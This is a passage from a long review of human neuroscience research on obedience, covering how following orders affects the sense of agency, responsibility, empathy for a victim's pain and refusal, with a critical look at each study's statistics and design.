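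In the group as a whole, only the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes part of the brain's language system, was more active under orders. The researchers suggest that it was processing the wording of the instructions. No area was significantly more active in free choice. An earlier scanner study from the same group had found greater frontal activity during free choice, and the researchers think the difference may have arisen because the experimenter in the earlier study was in the room with the agents.

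The better-known result is a correlation across individuals in the medial frontal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Agents whose binding decreased less under orders showed relatively more activity there under orders than in free choice. Activity in this area was similarly related to responsibility ratings, and each relationship remained when the researchers controlled for the other measure. Activity there was unrelated to how closely people's estimates followed the true delays, so it does not seem to have simply reflected skill at judging time.

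Other experiments have linked this area to choosing an action voluntarily, resolving a conflict between two possible actions and stopping an action already planned. Caspar and colleagues propose that people who kept their sense of agency were trying to act autonomously, and that this conflicted with the order. They describe this as an interpretation to test with direct measures of behaviour.

The phrase "preserved agency" also needs care. Orders had no average effect on binding in the scanner, but the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 49 milliseconds, so many of these agents must have shown stronger binding under orders than in free choice. The researchers say they cannot tell whether a large drop in someone's score came from weak binding under orders or unusually strong binding in free choice. The relationship needs repeating in a larger sample because the study had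 25 people and used a noisy difference score.

Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) scanned civilians and military officer cadets in the roles of agent and commander. This time, binding was weaker when participants followed orders than when they chose freely, in both roles. Binding correlated with activity in several regions, including the precuneus (towards the top and back of the brain), parts of the frontal lobe and the occipital lobe. The reported regions include the superior frontal gyrus but not the medial frontal gyrus. The superior frontal gyrus extends onto the inner surface of the brain, so it may overlap with the area found in 2021. The occipital lobe mainly processes vision, so its correlation with binding may partly reflect how closely people watched the task.

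Caspar and colleagues found no differences between cadets and civilians at corrected thresholds. These thresholds require stronger evidence because separately testing the many thousands of small volumes in a brain scan would otherwise produce many false positives. They conclude from the lack of differences that people's daily environment has minimal influence on the neural basis of moral decisions.

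This conclusion is too strong for the size of the sample. According to BIAL Foundation's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025), a release from the study's funder, the researchers compared 19 cadets with 24 civilians. Even for a single measurement with no correction, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. The cadets were also being trained to take responsibility for their actions. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the release that the results might differ for people who merely carry out orders. The results for privates in the 2020 study give some reason to expect that.

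### From brain activity to felt authorship

Brain activity was always likely to differ between free choice and orders, because people under orders hear different words, have no decision to make and may feel tense. Finding such a difference does not make the effect of orders more real than it was when people reported it, or show which of these changes matters.

The N1 is useful evidence against the idea that people respond normally to the outcomes of ordered actions and only later describe themselves as less involved to avoid blame, a possibility that estimates and ratings leave open. It occurs too early for participants to adjust it to suit a story. However, it measures the response to a tone, which sounded whether or not the victim received a shock, so it does not show how the agent's brain responds to the victim's pain.

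To interpret the scans, researchers have to infer from an active brain area what the person was experiencing. This inference is only as reliable as the link between the area and a particular mental process. An area that responds in many kinds of task gives weak evidence about any one of them. As an invented example, suppose the medial frontal area is active in 80% of tasks that involve a conflict between two actions and in 40% of tasks that do not. If conflict and no conflict seemed equally likely beforehand, activity there raises the probability of conflict from 50% to 67%, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4). Even if the activity does reflect conflict, an agent might feel torn because she wants to spare the victim, because she dislikes being told what to do, or because she wants the money on a trial when the order is to spare. Scans taken while people refuse orders raise the same problem.

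Brain activity that distinguishes free from instructed choice may also differ from the activity that accompanies *feeling* free. *Brain correlates of subjective freedom of choice* (2013) reports an experiment in which people rated how freely they had chosen. Choices they experienced as free involved an area towards the back of the brain, separate from the areas that usually distinguish free from instructed choices.

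Research on orders could similarly ask agents after each trial how much control they felt. In the 2020 study, Caspar and colleagues decided against ratings of agency on each trial because no agent could doubt that his own keypress had produced the outcome. That is a good reason not to ask who caused the tone, but people can still differ in how much control they felt. The most informative comparison would be among ordered trials alone, where the situation stays the same. A smaller N1 on trials when an agent reported less control would be much better evidence about felt authorship than the average difference between obeying and choosing.

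## Empathy and guilt towards a victim harmed on orders

The N1 measures agents' response to a tone, not their reaction to the victim's pain. In *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2020) used fMRI to record that reaction directly. They expected agents to respond less to pain they caused on orders than to the same pain caused by choice.

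### Watching the shock

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, kept the trial structure of the 2020 study. As in the 2021 scanner experiment, the participant watches the victim's hand by video, and a recorded voice either gives an order or lets her decide. Any shock comes 2.5 to 6 seconds after she presses a key. An arrow appears as a reminder to look at the hand, which twitches when shocked. The participant earns five cents per shock. After some trials, she rates how painful the shock looked on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

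The long delay lets researchers separate brain activity related to the keypress from activity related to the victim's pain. It also rules out interval estimates as a measure of agency, because changes in agency no longer measurably affect them when the delay exceeds about four seconds. The 2020 evidence of weaker agency therefore comes from responsibility ratings.

Agents knew the shocks were equally strong in both conditions, but they rated them as less painful when following orders. They also felt less responsible. Ray Williams adds in a blog post about the study that they reported feeling less guilty.

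The scans showed that several brain areas responded less to the shocks when participants gave them under orders. Two of these, the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and the insula (folded beneath the side of the brain), are active both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. Some evidence from rodents suggests that the anterior cingulate plays a causal role in responses to others' pain. When researchers deactivate it, the animals are less distressed by another animal's distress and give less weight to another animal's pain when choosing between rewards. Orders also reduced activity in part of the temporal lobe, in the dorsal striatum deep inside the brain, and in the temporoparietal junction, which helps people understand what others are thinking.

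Since each of these areas has several functions, the researchers also used "signatures", which are patterns of activity across the whole brain. A signature gives each small volume of the brain a weight, learned from earlier scans. The researchers multiply the activity in each volume by its weight and add up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here *a* is the difference in activity between trials with and without a shock, and *w* is the weight. The signature used in 2022 was trained on scans of people looking at pictures of body parts in pain. In the 2020 study, orders lowered agents' scores on signatures of both vicarious pain and guilt.

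### How much the response fell

The follow-up recruited 40 people to match the 2020 study's sample size. It also compared its participants' pain signatures with those of the earlier agents, about 31 of whom were included, judging by the degrees of freedom. When the earlier agents chose freely, their signatures were 0.33, 0.42 and 0.69 standard deviations higher than those in the follow-up's three conditions. When they followed orders, the differences were 0.03, 0.16 and 0.44 (the 0.03 corrects an apparent decimal error, using the reported *t* value). Orders therefore lowered the signature by roughly 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect.

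The signature remained above zero under orders (p < 0.002). With about 31 people, a p-value that low means the average was at least 0.6 standard deviations above zero. If scores varied about as much in both conditions, orders reduced the response by at most about a third.

Part of this drop could have come from repetition, since seeing more shocks may have dulled the agents' response. A news item from the University of Amsterdam reports that agents gave more shocks under orders than when they chose freely, and Williams gives averages of about 30 out of 60 under orders and 23 out of 60 when they chose freely. Seven extra shocks are probably too few to explain the whole difference. The team's scanner studies also exclude people who give fewer than five shocks in a condition, because so few trials do not give a reliable average. This rule removed 12 of the 40 participants in the follow-up, so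 the scans probably underrepresent people who are especially reluctant to cause pain.

Later studies did not reproduce the lower pain ratings. In a 2022 EEG experiment, participants rated the victim's pain similarly whether they had decided on the shock or passed on an order (Bayes factor 0.081). In *When the brain says "No!"*, where agents could disobey, average pain ratings were 587 for shocks given on orders and 449 for shocks given despite an order not to. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the 2020 result. Neither experiment repeated the original comparison between an agent's free and ordered shocks, but both give reason to be cautious about concluding that orders make pain look milder.

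### Guilt over animated harm

In *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, Cheng, Chou and colleagues (2021) examined why some people feel guiltier than others when they follow orders. They recruited 61 volunteers aged 20 to 30 and analysed data from 56. In the scanner, participants received written orders to press a button, which started a short animation of three still pictures. The animations showed characters with hidden faces, and in some one person physically hurt another, while in others a person did something harmless.

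After the scan, participants saw a sample of the animations again and rated their guilt from −7 ("rewarding") to 7 ("very much guilty"). The average was 4.13 for harmful actions and 0.97 for neutral ones (p < 0.001). Participants also took about 90 milliseconds longer to start the harmful animations than the neutral ones (p = 0.04), but those who started the harmful ones faster reported more guilt.

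Participants also completed a questionnaire about psychopathic traits such as fearlessness and coldheartedness. It was designed for the general population, and nobody in the sample had a psychiatric diagnosis. Participants with higher total scores reported less guilt (r = −0.29, p = 0.028), but the scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in guilt. Participants who reported more guilt also showed a greater difference in activity between harmful and neutral animations in the anterior midcingulate cortex, an area associated with guilt and with seeing other people in pain.

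The title's claim that psychopathic traits "mediate" the relationship between guilt and brain activity is doubtful. In their mediation analysis, Cheng and colleagues modelled guilt as affecting psychopathic traits, which in turn affect brain activity. Each additional point of guilt was associated with a trait score 4.1 points lower. With guilt held constant, each additional trait point was associated with 0.005 units more activity. The indirect effect is therefore −4.1 × 0.005, or about −0.02, so it cannot explain the overall relationship between guilt and activity, which was positive. They also modelled a lasting personality trait as a result of guilt felt during one experiment, when the reverse is more plausible.

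These findings are hard to compare with the 2020 study because they come from animations, in which nobody was hurt. A guilt rating for an animation may reflect what a participant thinks she would feel, or ought to feel, if the harm were real. Agents in the 2020 study saw a real person's hand twitch and were paid for causing it. Caspar and colleagues suggest that having a real victim matters, because an earlier study with a virtual victim did not find the usual activity in the insula and anterior cingulate. But Cheng and colleagues did find insula activity with animations, so a real victim is not always necessary to produce it.

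The scanner task also had no free-choice condition, so it cannot show whether orders reduced guilt. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues assigned 50 other people to follow orders or choose freely. Those under orders felt more strongly that harmful actions violated their will (6.49 against 4.29 on a scale from 1 to 7), but the researchers did not compare the two groups' guilt. The contrast between harmful and neutral animations is also ambiguous, since midcingulate activity may reflect the sight of violence rather than guilt about starting it. Cheng and colleagues suggest a control condition in which people watch the same harmful scenes without having followed an order to start them.

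### Does weaker agency reduce empathy?

Caspar and colleagues suggested in 2020 that people who shock a victim on orders might respond less to the victim's pain because they feel less responsible for the shock, and so less guilty.

But the order could also affect each of these separately, or the effect could run the other way. For example, an agent who listens closely to the experimenter may pay less attention to the victim's hand. If the shock then seems mild, she may feel less responsible. Lamm, Nusbaum and colleagues (2007), in *What Are You Feeling?*, studied attention and the interpretation of an injury as separate influences on empathy for pain, and an order could change either. An article from the British Psychological Society speculates that people evolved an ability to reduce their empathy when disobeying an order would put them at risk, and this ability would not require any loss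 of agency.

A correlation between the drops in agency and empathy would not show that one causes the other. Suppose people differ in how strongly authority affects them, and call this sensitivity *s*. If an order reduces agency by *a* × *s* and empathy by *b* × *s*, people with a larger drop in one will tend to have a larger drop in the other, even if neither affects the other. Adding responsibility to a statistical model as a mediator would not solve this problem, because the experiment varies only whether an order is given.

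Better evidence comes from experiments that vary responsibility without giving orders. PsyPost's *Brain imaging study reveals blunted empathic response to others pain* (2021) notes that parts of the anterior cingulate and insula respond more when people are solely to blame for someone's pain. Caspar and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and others in which the response was weaker when the participant's action was only one of the causes. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors*, a review of research on empathy for pain, describes another in which people watched faces in pain while their own responsibility for the pain varied. These experiments make the proposed link plausible, but sharing responsibility with another cause is different from being ordered to cause the pain alone.

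The 2022 follow-up provides some evidence that reported responsibility can drop sharply without a measurable drop in the response to pain. Participants who relayed orders instead of making the decision rated their responsibility about 25 percentage points lower, but their pain signature did not differ (Bayes factor 0.277). These participants were already one step removed from the shock, so the result may not apply to someone who presses the key herself.

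A direct test would change agency while keeping the order and the shock the same. One group of agents ordered to give a shock would have a single button, while another could choose among seven buttons that all gave the same shock, since earlier work with harmless tones found stronger binding when people had more buttons. Separate trials with short delays would check whether the extra buttons also strengthened binding under orders. If they did, and agents with more buttons also responded more strongly to the victim's pain, agency would be a plausible cause. The researchers would also need to measure how closely agents watched the hand, in case choosing a button made them more attentive.

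To test whether empathy affects the sense of agency, rather than the reverse, the researchers could change how painful the shock seems. In some blocks, they might tell agents that a cream had numbed the victim's hand, while keeping the order and the buttons the same. If agents then reported less control over the shock, part of the relationship would come from empathy affecting agency. A drop in responsibility ratings alone would be harder to interpret, because causing less pain is a good reason to accept less blame.

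Brain stimulation can also provide causal evidence, but its effects may be too broad to answer this question. *When the brain says “No!”* describes a virtual version of Milgram's experiment in which participants were quicker to harm an avatar on orders after stimulation reduced activity in their right temporoparietal junction. The researchers interpreted this as an effect on perspective-taking, but *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* cites evidence that the same area supports the sense of agency. Stimulating it could therefore change agency and empathy independently, as an order might.

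### A weaker response is not indifference

In the 2020 results, the pain signature remained well above zero under orders, so they do not show that agents were indifferent to the victim's pain. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people following orders still reported considerable guilt about harming an animated character. Someone whose guilt rating falls under orders can still feel bad about what she did.

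The scans also measure only part of what people usually mean by empathy. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* distinguishes sharing another person's feelings from empathic concern, in which people clearly distinguish themselves from the other person. A nurse who has given thousands of injections may hardly flinch at the needle and still care whether it hurts. An agent under orders could likewise share less of the victim's pain without caring less about her.

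It is also unclear whether a weaker response leads people to do more harm. The University of Amsterdam's news item claims that the reduced activity at least partly explains why people commit immoral acts under coercion. But agents gave about 30 shocks under orders because the experimenter ordered a shock on half of the 60 trials. The higher number therefore does not show that reduced empathy made them more willing to hurt the victim. Caspar was more cautious in Neuroscience News' *Why Obeying Orders Can Make Us Do Terrible Things* and left open whether weakened empathy explains why so few people resist immoral orders.

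## Giving, relaying and receiving orders

When someone obeys an order, both that person and the one who gave it contribute to the outcome. Most of the experiments described so far measured only the person who pressed the key, so they could not test Milgram's idea that responsibility passes to the person giving the order. Even so, Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and voluntary control*, credits the coercion experiments with reviving Milgram's hypotheses.

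In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard studied the commander's sense of agency by having another participant give the orders. Under their "socially optimistic" hypothesis, the commander feels strong agency and responsibility even if the agent does not. Under their "socially pessimistic" hypothesis, neither does, because one person chooses the action and the other carries it out. If the optimistic hypothesis is right, a commander should judge the delay before the tone to be shorter when she gives the orders than when she watches the agent choose. If the pessimistic hypothesis is right, her estimates should be the same in both cases.

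### Commanders who give spoken orders

In the first experiment, 36 women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the coercive condition, the commander stood next to the agent and told her on each trial whether to give a shock. Both earned five cents per shock. In the free-choice condition, the commander sat at another table and watched. The commander and the agent separately estimated the delay between the agent's keypress and the tone. The table shows the average estimates in milliseconds for the 35 women analysed.

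| Who gave the estimate | Agent chose freely | Commander gave the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 437 | 487 |
| Commander | 475 | 477 |

Agents' estimates were 50 milliseconds longer under orders (p < 0.001), although the orders came from another participant who would soon swap places with them. Caspar and colleagues conclude that the effect does not require an authority figure. But an experimenter had set the rules and sat in the corner of the room, so the orders had some authority behind them.

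Commanders' estimates hardly changed, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 favoured no difference. Yet they rated their responsibility at 81.5% when they gave orders, close to the 89% that agents reported when choosing freely and about twice the 41% they reported under orders.

Only the women who both chose the outcome and pressed the key gave clearly shorter estimates. This fits the pessimistic hypothesis, but the commander was timing someone else's key press and could not know exactly when it would come, which by itself could have lengthened her estimates. Caspar and colleagues also acknowledge that the commanders only spoke, whereas the agents moved, so the two roles differed in movement as well as power.

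Women who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire showed a larger gap between their estimates as commanders giving orders and as agents choosing freely (p = 0.007). The article is inconsistent about which trait was linked to this gap. The results section reports a link with the secondary subscale (impulsivity and poor behavioural control) and no significant link with the primary one (callousness), but the discussion refers to primary psychopathy. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, so the finding needs repeating before anyone draws conclusions about callous leaders.

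### Commanders who press a key

In the second experiment, with 31 women in the analysis, the commander had her own keyboard. She pressed "shock" or "no shock", and an instruction appeared on the agent's screen. The agent then pressed a key, which produced the tone. Commanders wore headphones so they could not hear the agent's keypress, and they estimated the delay between their own keypress and the tone.

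The experiment had three conditions. In one, the agent had to follow the commander's instruction. In another, she had to follow an instruction that matched the commander's choice only half the time, and both women knew this. In the free-choice condition, the agent saw the commander's instruction but could ignore it.

This design removed two confounds. Commanders now made a movement, so the lack of one could no longer explain their results. Agents now saw an instruction before every keypress, not only when under orders, so orders no longer added an extra event to the trial. They still gave longer estimates when they had to obey.

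| Condition | What decided the outcome | Agent's estimate (ms) | Agent's responsibility rating (%) | Commander's responsibility rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Agent | 372 | 83 | 42 |
| Orders matching the commander's choice | Commander | 413 | 37 | 90 |
| Orders matching at random | Chance | 411 | 36 | 64 |

The ratings look much like a transfer of responsibility. From free choice to matching orders, the agents' average rating fell by 46 points and the commanders' rose by 48. Compared with matching orders, when chance decided, the agents claimed no more responsibility and the commanders claimed 26 points less, so some of the responsibility went to neither. The same women rated both roles in a questionnaire after the session, which may have encouraged them to make the ratings complement each other.

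The commanders' ratings also depended on more than how often they got what they chose. Agents who were free to ignore the instruction followed it on about two thirds of trials, more often than the random instructions matched the commander's choice. Yet commanders felt less responsible when the agent was free. They may have found it easier to assign responsibility to a person who had her own choice than to a random process. Money may also have played a role, because the commander earned nothing from shocks in the free-choice condition.

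The commanders' delay estimates did not show the same pattern as their ratings. The true delay varied with the agent's reaction time, so the researchers subtracted it from each estimate. They found no significant difference between the three conditions (p > 0.3), which they take as support for the pessimistic hypothesis.

That conclusion has two weaknesses. The commanders' delays were longer and more variable than the agents', which makes a difference harder to detect, although Caspar and colleagues reply that other studies have found binding at delays of up to four seconds. More seriously, the commander chose and pressed a key in all three conditions, and her keypress never delivered the shock directly. The experiment therefore suggests that greater influence over the outcome did not strengthen binding, but it cannot show whether binding was weak throughout.

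### Relaying someone else's order

Many people who give orders are passing on orders they have received. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar and colleagues compared commanders, who chose each order, with intermediaries, who relayed the experimenter's orders. Participants pressed a button to send the order to a human agent (a confederate) and watched by video as the agent carried it out. Commanders also completed trials in which a mechanical device, called a robot in the study, pressed the key.

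The lower responsibility ratings that intermediaries gave in the scanner experiment also appeared in the EEG experiment that followed.

| Role | Scanner experiment (%) | EEG experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of a robot | 82 | 86 |
| Commander of a human | 81 | 76 |
| Intermediary with a human | 56 | 56 |

Only the EEG experiment included interval estimates, again of the delay between the participant's own keypress and the tone. Usable estimates from 28 of the 48 participants provided strong evidence that the estimates did not depend on the condition (Bayes factor 0.036), so binding was about as strong in people who relayed an order as in those who had chosen it. Caspar and colleagues point out that binding could have been equally weak or equally strong across conditions, because nobody in the experiment delivered the shock directly.

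Intermediaries' estimates varied less from person to person than commanders' did, which the researchers suggest may reflect greater conformity. A simpler explanation is that intermediaries relayed about 30 orders of each kind, while some commanders ordered very few shocks or very many. Some of the commanders' averages were therefore based on only a handful of trials, and such averages vary more by chance.

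By contrast, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency in free and coerced moral decision-making*, a 2025 scanner study of civilians and officer cadets, found that commanders showed weaker binding when they were under orders themselves. These commanders were in effect intermediaries, so it may matter after all whether the person giving an order has chosen it.

#### Responses to the victim's pain

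The scans showed no measurable difference between commanders and intermediaries, but with 23 people and strict thresholds, a difference had to be large, about 0.9 standard deviations, for the whole-brain analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Parts of the brain associated with observing actions and other people responded more strongly in agents who chose freely in the 2020 study than in commanders who chose freely. This suggests that people respond more to a victim's pain when they press the key themselves, but the two groups came from separate experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible.

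The EEG experiment focused on the P3, a positive potential measured here about 340 to 440 milliseconds after the tone. The P3 was larger when the victim received a shock than when she did not, and the researchers used the size of this difference to measure participants' response to her pain. The difference averaged 8.5 microvolts when participants commanded a robot, 5.1 when they commanded a human and 5.4 when they relayed orders to a human. There was moderate evidence that the response was larger when participants commanded a robot than when they commanded a human (Bayes factor 4.1), but the evidence that it was larger than when they relayed orders was inconclusive (2.2).

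Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can shift responsibility onto a human agent but not onto a machine. This fits the results of this experiment, where responsibility ratings were higher with the robot, but the scanner experiment found no clear difference in ratings. Attention could also explain the result, since participants could see the agent on screen and a person may draw more attention away from the victim's hand than a device does.

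A third experiment, with 20 people in the main analysis, used only the robot. The victim's hand twitched on every trial, but only some shocks were painful, so the sight of movement could not explain the P3. The P3 difference between painful and painless shocks was 4.2 microvolts for commanders and 2.0 for intermediaries (p = 0.018). Choosing the order, rather than relaying it, seems to strengthen the response to the victim's pain when a robot carries out the order.

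In the EEG experiment, commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks (r = −0.39), and those with longer interval estimates ordered more (r = 0.44). The researchers suggest that a stronger sense of agency makes people less willing to cause harm. Ordering more shocks could also lengthen a commander's average estimate. In both 2018 experiments, estimates were longer on trials with a shock, although in the first this difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for the true delays.

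### Leaders and followers without harm

In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) studied a chain of actions between two people in which no one was ordered to hurt anyone. One participant, the leader, pressed a key when she liked. A tone followed 100 to 600 milliseconds later and signalled the follower to press a key as fast as possible. In the second experiment, the follower's keypress also produced a tone. Both people knew in advance which delay to attend to, and one of them estimated it after each trial.

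Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers overall in both experiments (p = 0.010 in each). The difference appeared for the delay between the leader's keypress and her tone, and for the delay between that tone and the follower's keypress, but not for the delay between the follower's keypress and the final tone (p = 0.31). A leader's sense of agency may therefore extend to another person's action but not to its outcome.

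The evidence for this boundary is weak, because the test of whether the leader's advantage differed between the three delays was not significant (p = 0.094). Leaders were also free to choose when to act, while followers had to react quickly. The critical review *Sense of agency in joint action* notes that binding for a partner's action could reflect a sense of agency for oneself, for the partner or for the pair.

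Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard cite the result for the final tone to support the pessimistic hypothesis. But Pfister and colleagues suggest that the final tone may have come too long after the leader's keypress, with too many events in between. The same could be true for the commanders in the second 2018 experiment, who estimated an interval that included the agent's reaction and keypress.

Studies that ask people directly suggest a stronger sense of agency. In *Sense of Agency During Group Control* (Galang, Cracco and colleagues, 2025), participants made virtual people clap or streetlamps turn on. They reported more agency when a larger proportion responded, and in two of the four experiments this increase was greater for the virtual people than for the lamps. Like the commanders' responsibility ratings, these reports suggest that people take credit for what others do at their command.

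### Responsibility that nobody takes

People can also feel less responsible when others are involved, which is called diffusion of responsibility. *Only giving orders?* cites a variant of Milgram's experiment in which someone other than the participant gave the shocks. According to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, 92.5% of participants obeyed fully in this variant, compared with about 65% in the standard version.

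The pattern was less simple for the number of shocks in the 2018 experiments. In the first, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In the second, they ordered fewer (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues suggest that agents in the second experiment could conceal their responsibility for a shock because the victim could not tell whether they or the commander had decided on it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but researchers could test it by telling victims who made each decision.

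People may also feel less agency around others even when they aren't trying to shift blame. *Losing Control in Social Situations* describes a game in which participants reported less agency when another player was involved, however many points they lost. If they had been trying to shift blame, the reduction should have been larger after heavy losses. Nobody gave orders in this game, so part of the loss of agency in a chain of command may come simply from the presence of another person who could act.

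### Does felt authorship move up the chain?

Reported responsibility seems to move up the chain of command with the decision. Commanders claim most of it when they choose the order and much less when they relay one or when the agent can ignore them. The timing evidence shows no similar shift. In the first 2018 experiment, time estimates shortened only for the person who both chose the outcome and made the movement that produced it. Commanders who chose to order a shock presumably wanted the shock or the five cents it brought, yet their estimates were like those of onlookers.

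Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard conclude that a full sense of agency requires manual control of the outcome. This is plausible, but binding may be a poor measure of felt authorship in someone who acts through another person. An officer could feel fully responsible for an attack without perceiving the time between her order and the explosion as any shorter.

In a better test, commanders would press a key that delivers the shock either directly or through an agent who must obey. The experimenters could record the agents' reaction times and add the same delays to the direct trials. If commanders still gave longer estimates when an agent carried out the order, the longer delay could not be the reason, and there would be much stronger evidence that people feel less agency when they act through someone else.

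## Who refuses an immoral order, and what predicts it

Almost everyone in the experiments on orders obeyed. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, reports that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed. Of these, 21 refused to give shocks, three gave shocks against her orders, and three always pressed the opposite key to the one she ordered. Such obedience makes it easier to study how orders affect the sense of agency, but it leaves too few refusals to show who refuses or why.

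The engaged followership explanation holds that volunteers obey because they have come to help with science. Caspar doubts that this fully explains obedience. In Milgram's studies, more people disobeyed when the experimenter left the room or the learner sat nearby, although their wish to help science was presumably the same.

### Making refusal possible

Milgram's procedure allows each person at most one refusal, because the session ends when the volunteer stops. Brain recordings have to be averaged over many refusals, so Caspar gave agents a new order on each trial, which they could obey or refuse. She recruited 180 volunteers in pairs. The agent sat alone, heard recorded orders through headphones and watched the victim's hand by video. Of the 96 orders, 64 were to give a shock and 32 were to withhold it. Caspar used more shock orders because she expected people to become more willing to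 refuse if they were repeatedly told to cause pain.

The experimenter did not tell agents that they could refuse. If they asked whether they had to follow orders, she said she could not force them but that obeying would be better for the experiment. The refusal rate was the percentage of orders to shock after which the agent pressed the "no shock" button. Caspar calls these refusals prosocial disobedience, but a button press does not show whether the agent refused for the victim's sake.

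Each volunteer took part in one of six versions of the task. Some versions gave agents a reason to obey, some paid them five cents per shock, and some included a block of free choices.

| Reason to obey | Payment per shock | Free-choice block | People who said they deliberately disobeyed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 23 |
| No | No | Yes | 24 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16 |
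| No | Yes | No | 24 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 13 |

On average, agents refused 20% of orders to shock when they had a reason to obey and 43% when they had none. They refused 25% when shocks earned them money and 45% when shocks did not. Caspar randomly assigned people to these conditions, so the differences are evidence that having a reason to obey and being paid both make people refuse less often.

The reason Caspar gave the agents was that the researchers needed to measure muscle activity during button presses, as a check on an earlier brain study. She attached electrodes to their fingers to make this convincing. This reason was a cover story, although the shocks were real and Caspar presents her method as an alternative to the cover stories in Milgram's research. The cover story's strong effect supports the idea that people obey partly to help with research.

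The free-choice block may also have discouraged refusal. Some participants said they were willing to accept orders in one block because they had freedom in the other. A supplementary comparison showed fewer refusals when the task included free choice, but the main analysis showed no clear effect. Most earlier coercion experiments included a free-choice condition, which may be one reason so few people refused.

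Even in this design, orders increased the harm agents did. Agents who had both blocks gave an average of 31 shocks in 96 free choices and about 44 shocks under orders, obeying about 68% of the 64 orders to shock.

### Reasons for refusing and obeying

After the session, the 108 people who said they had deliberately disobeyed rated ten possible reasons for doing so. Those who refused more often gave more weight to moral reasons (r = 0.55) and, in the paid versions, less to making money (r = −0.49). They also gave more weight to wanting to be contrary (r = 0.33), so not every refusal was purely for the victim's sake.

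Caspar also analysed explanations from 70 people who had not deliberately disobeyed. Helping science and respect for authority each came up 31 times, and 17 people mentioned that the shocks were tolerable. Some people gave more than one reason.

Across the whole sample, refusal was more frequent among people who reported feeling more responsible (r = 0.30) and among those who reported feeling worse about giving shocks (r = 0.30). Each rating accounts for about 9% of the variation in refusal. The statistics may overstate the certainty of such results because they treat participants as independent. But partners swapped roles halfway through, and the refusal rates of the first and second agents in a pair were strongly correlated (r = 0.51), which suggests that second agents often copied or repaid the first.

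### Students of Rwandan origin in two countries

*On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* reports a version of the task with 144 students who had at least one Rwandan parent and were born after the 1994 genocide. The 72 students tested in Rwanda refused 4% of orders to give a shock, and the 72 tested in Belgium refused 36%.

The study again had several versions, in which agents earned money for giving shocks, earned nothing for them, or earned money and were also told explicitly that they were free to decide. The refusal rate did not clearly depend on the version, so the effect of payment found in 2021 did not recur. However, students in Rwanda refused so rarely that payment could hardly have lowered their rate further.

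The experiment cannot show why the two groups differed. Students in Rwanda scored higher on questionnaires about deference to authority, but the groups also lived under different political systems. The experimenter was a white woman in both countries, and her orders may have meant something different to students in Rwanda. The group in Rwanda included only four women, compared with 42 in Belgium, because the EEG cap did not fit over a common style of braided hair. Gender did not predict refusal in this sample.

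#### What went with refusal

The researchers had predicted that people would refuse more often if they felt more responsible, had a stronger sense of agency and responded more strongly to the victim's pain. They also expected refusal to be linked to midfrontal theta, a slow brain rhythm associated with monitoring one's performance. They thought frequent refusers would show less theta after hearing an order, as a sign of paying less attention to the experimenter, and more theta just before obeying an order to shock, as a sign of inner conflict.

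An exploratory analysis then compared seven predictors in a single regression. Each coefficient (beta) is how many standard deviations the refusal rate changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Predictor | Beta | p |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | 0.32 | < 0.001 |
| Theta before obeying an order to shock | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Submission to authority (questionnaire) | −0.22 | 0.006 |
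| Brain response to the victim's pain | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Reported family suffering in the genocide | 0.12 | > 0.1 |
| Moral concern about harm (questionnaire) | 0.08 | > 0.3 |
| Theta after an order to shock | −0.07 | > 0.3 |

The regression combined the two countries without including country as a predictor, so anything that differed between the groups could appear to predict refusal, even if unrelated to refusal within either group. Theta before obeying was about three times as high in Belgium as in Rwanda, so its large coefficient may partly reflect country. This is less of a concern for felt responsibility, because the two groups gave similar ratings (Bayes factor for a difference 0.21).

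People who often refuse see fewer shocks, so each shock may affect them more simply because it is less familiar. The researchers therefore added a final block to measure the response to pain, in which all participants only watched as a computer gave 14 shocks and withheld 14. Those who responded more strongly to these shocks had refused more often. This fits the earlier finding that orders reduce the response to a victim's pain, but it does not show that the reduction makes people obey.

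The interval estimates were of little use. The researchers excluded 78 of the 144 participants because their estimates did not rise reliably with the true delay. Among the remaining 66, estimates on obeyed trials did not predict refusal.

#### Identification with the experimenter

Some psychologists argue that people obey because they identify with the person in authority. In 2021, Caspar found evidence against a link between refusal and either identification or bonding with the experimenter (Bayes factors of about 0.12). But agents heard the experimenter only through headphones during the task, and if few felt close to her, a link would have been hard to detect.

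The students in Rwanda identified with the experimenter more than those in Belgium and refused less, as the identification theory predicts. Caspar treats their higher identification as further evidence that identification is not critical, but the comparison slightly favors the theory. It is weak evidence because the groups differed in so many other ways.

### Refusal in the scanner

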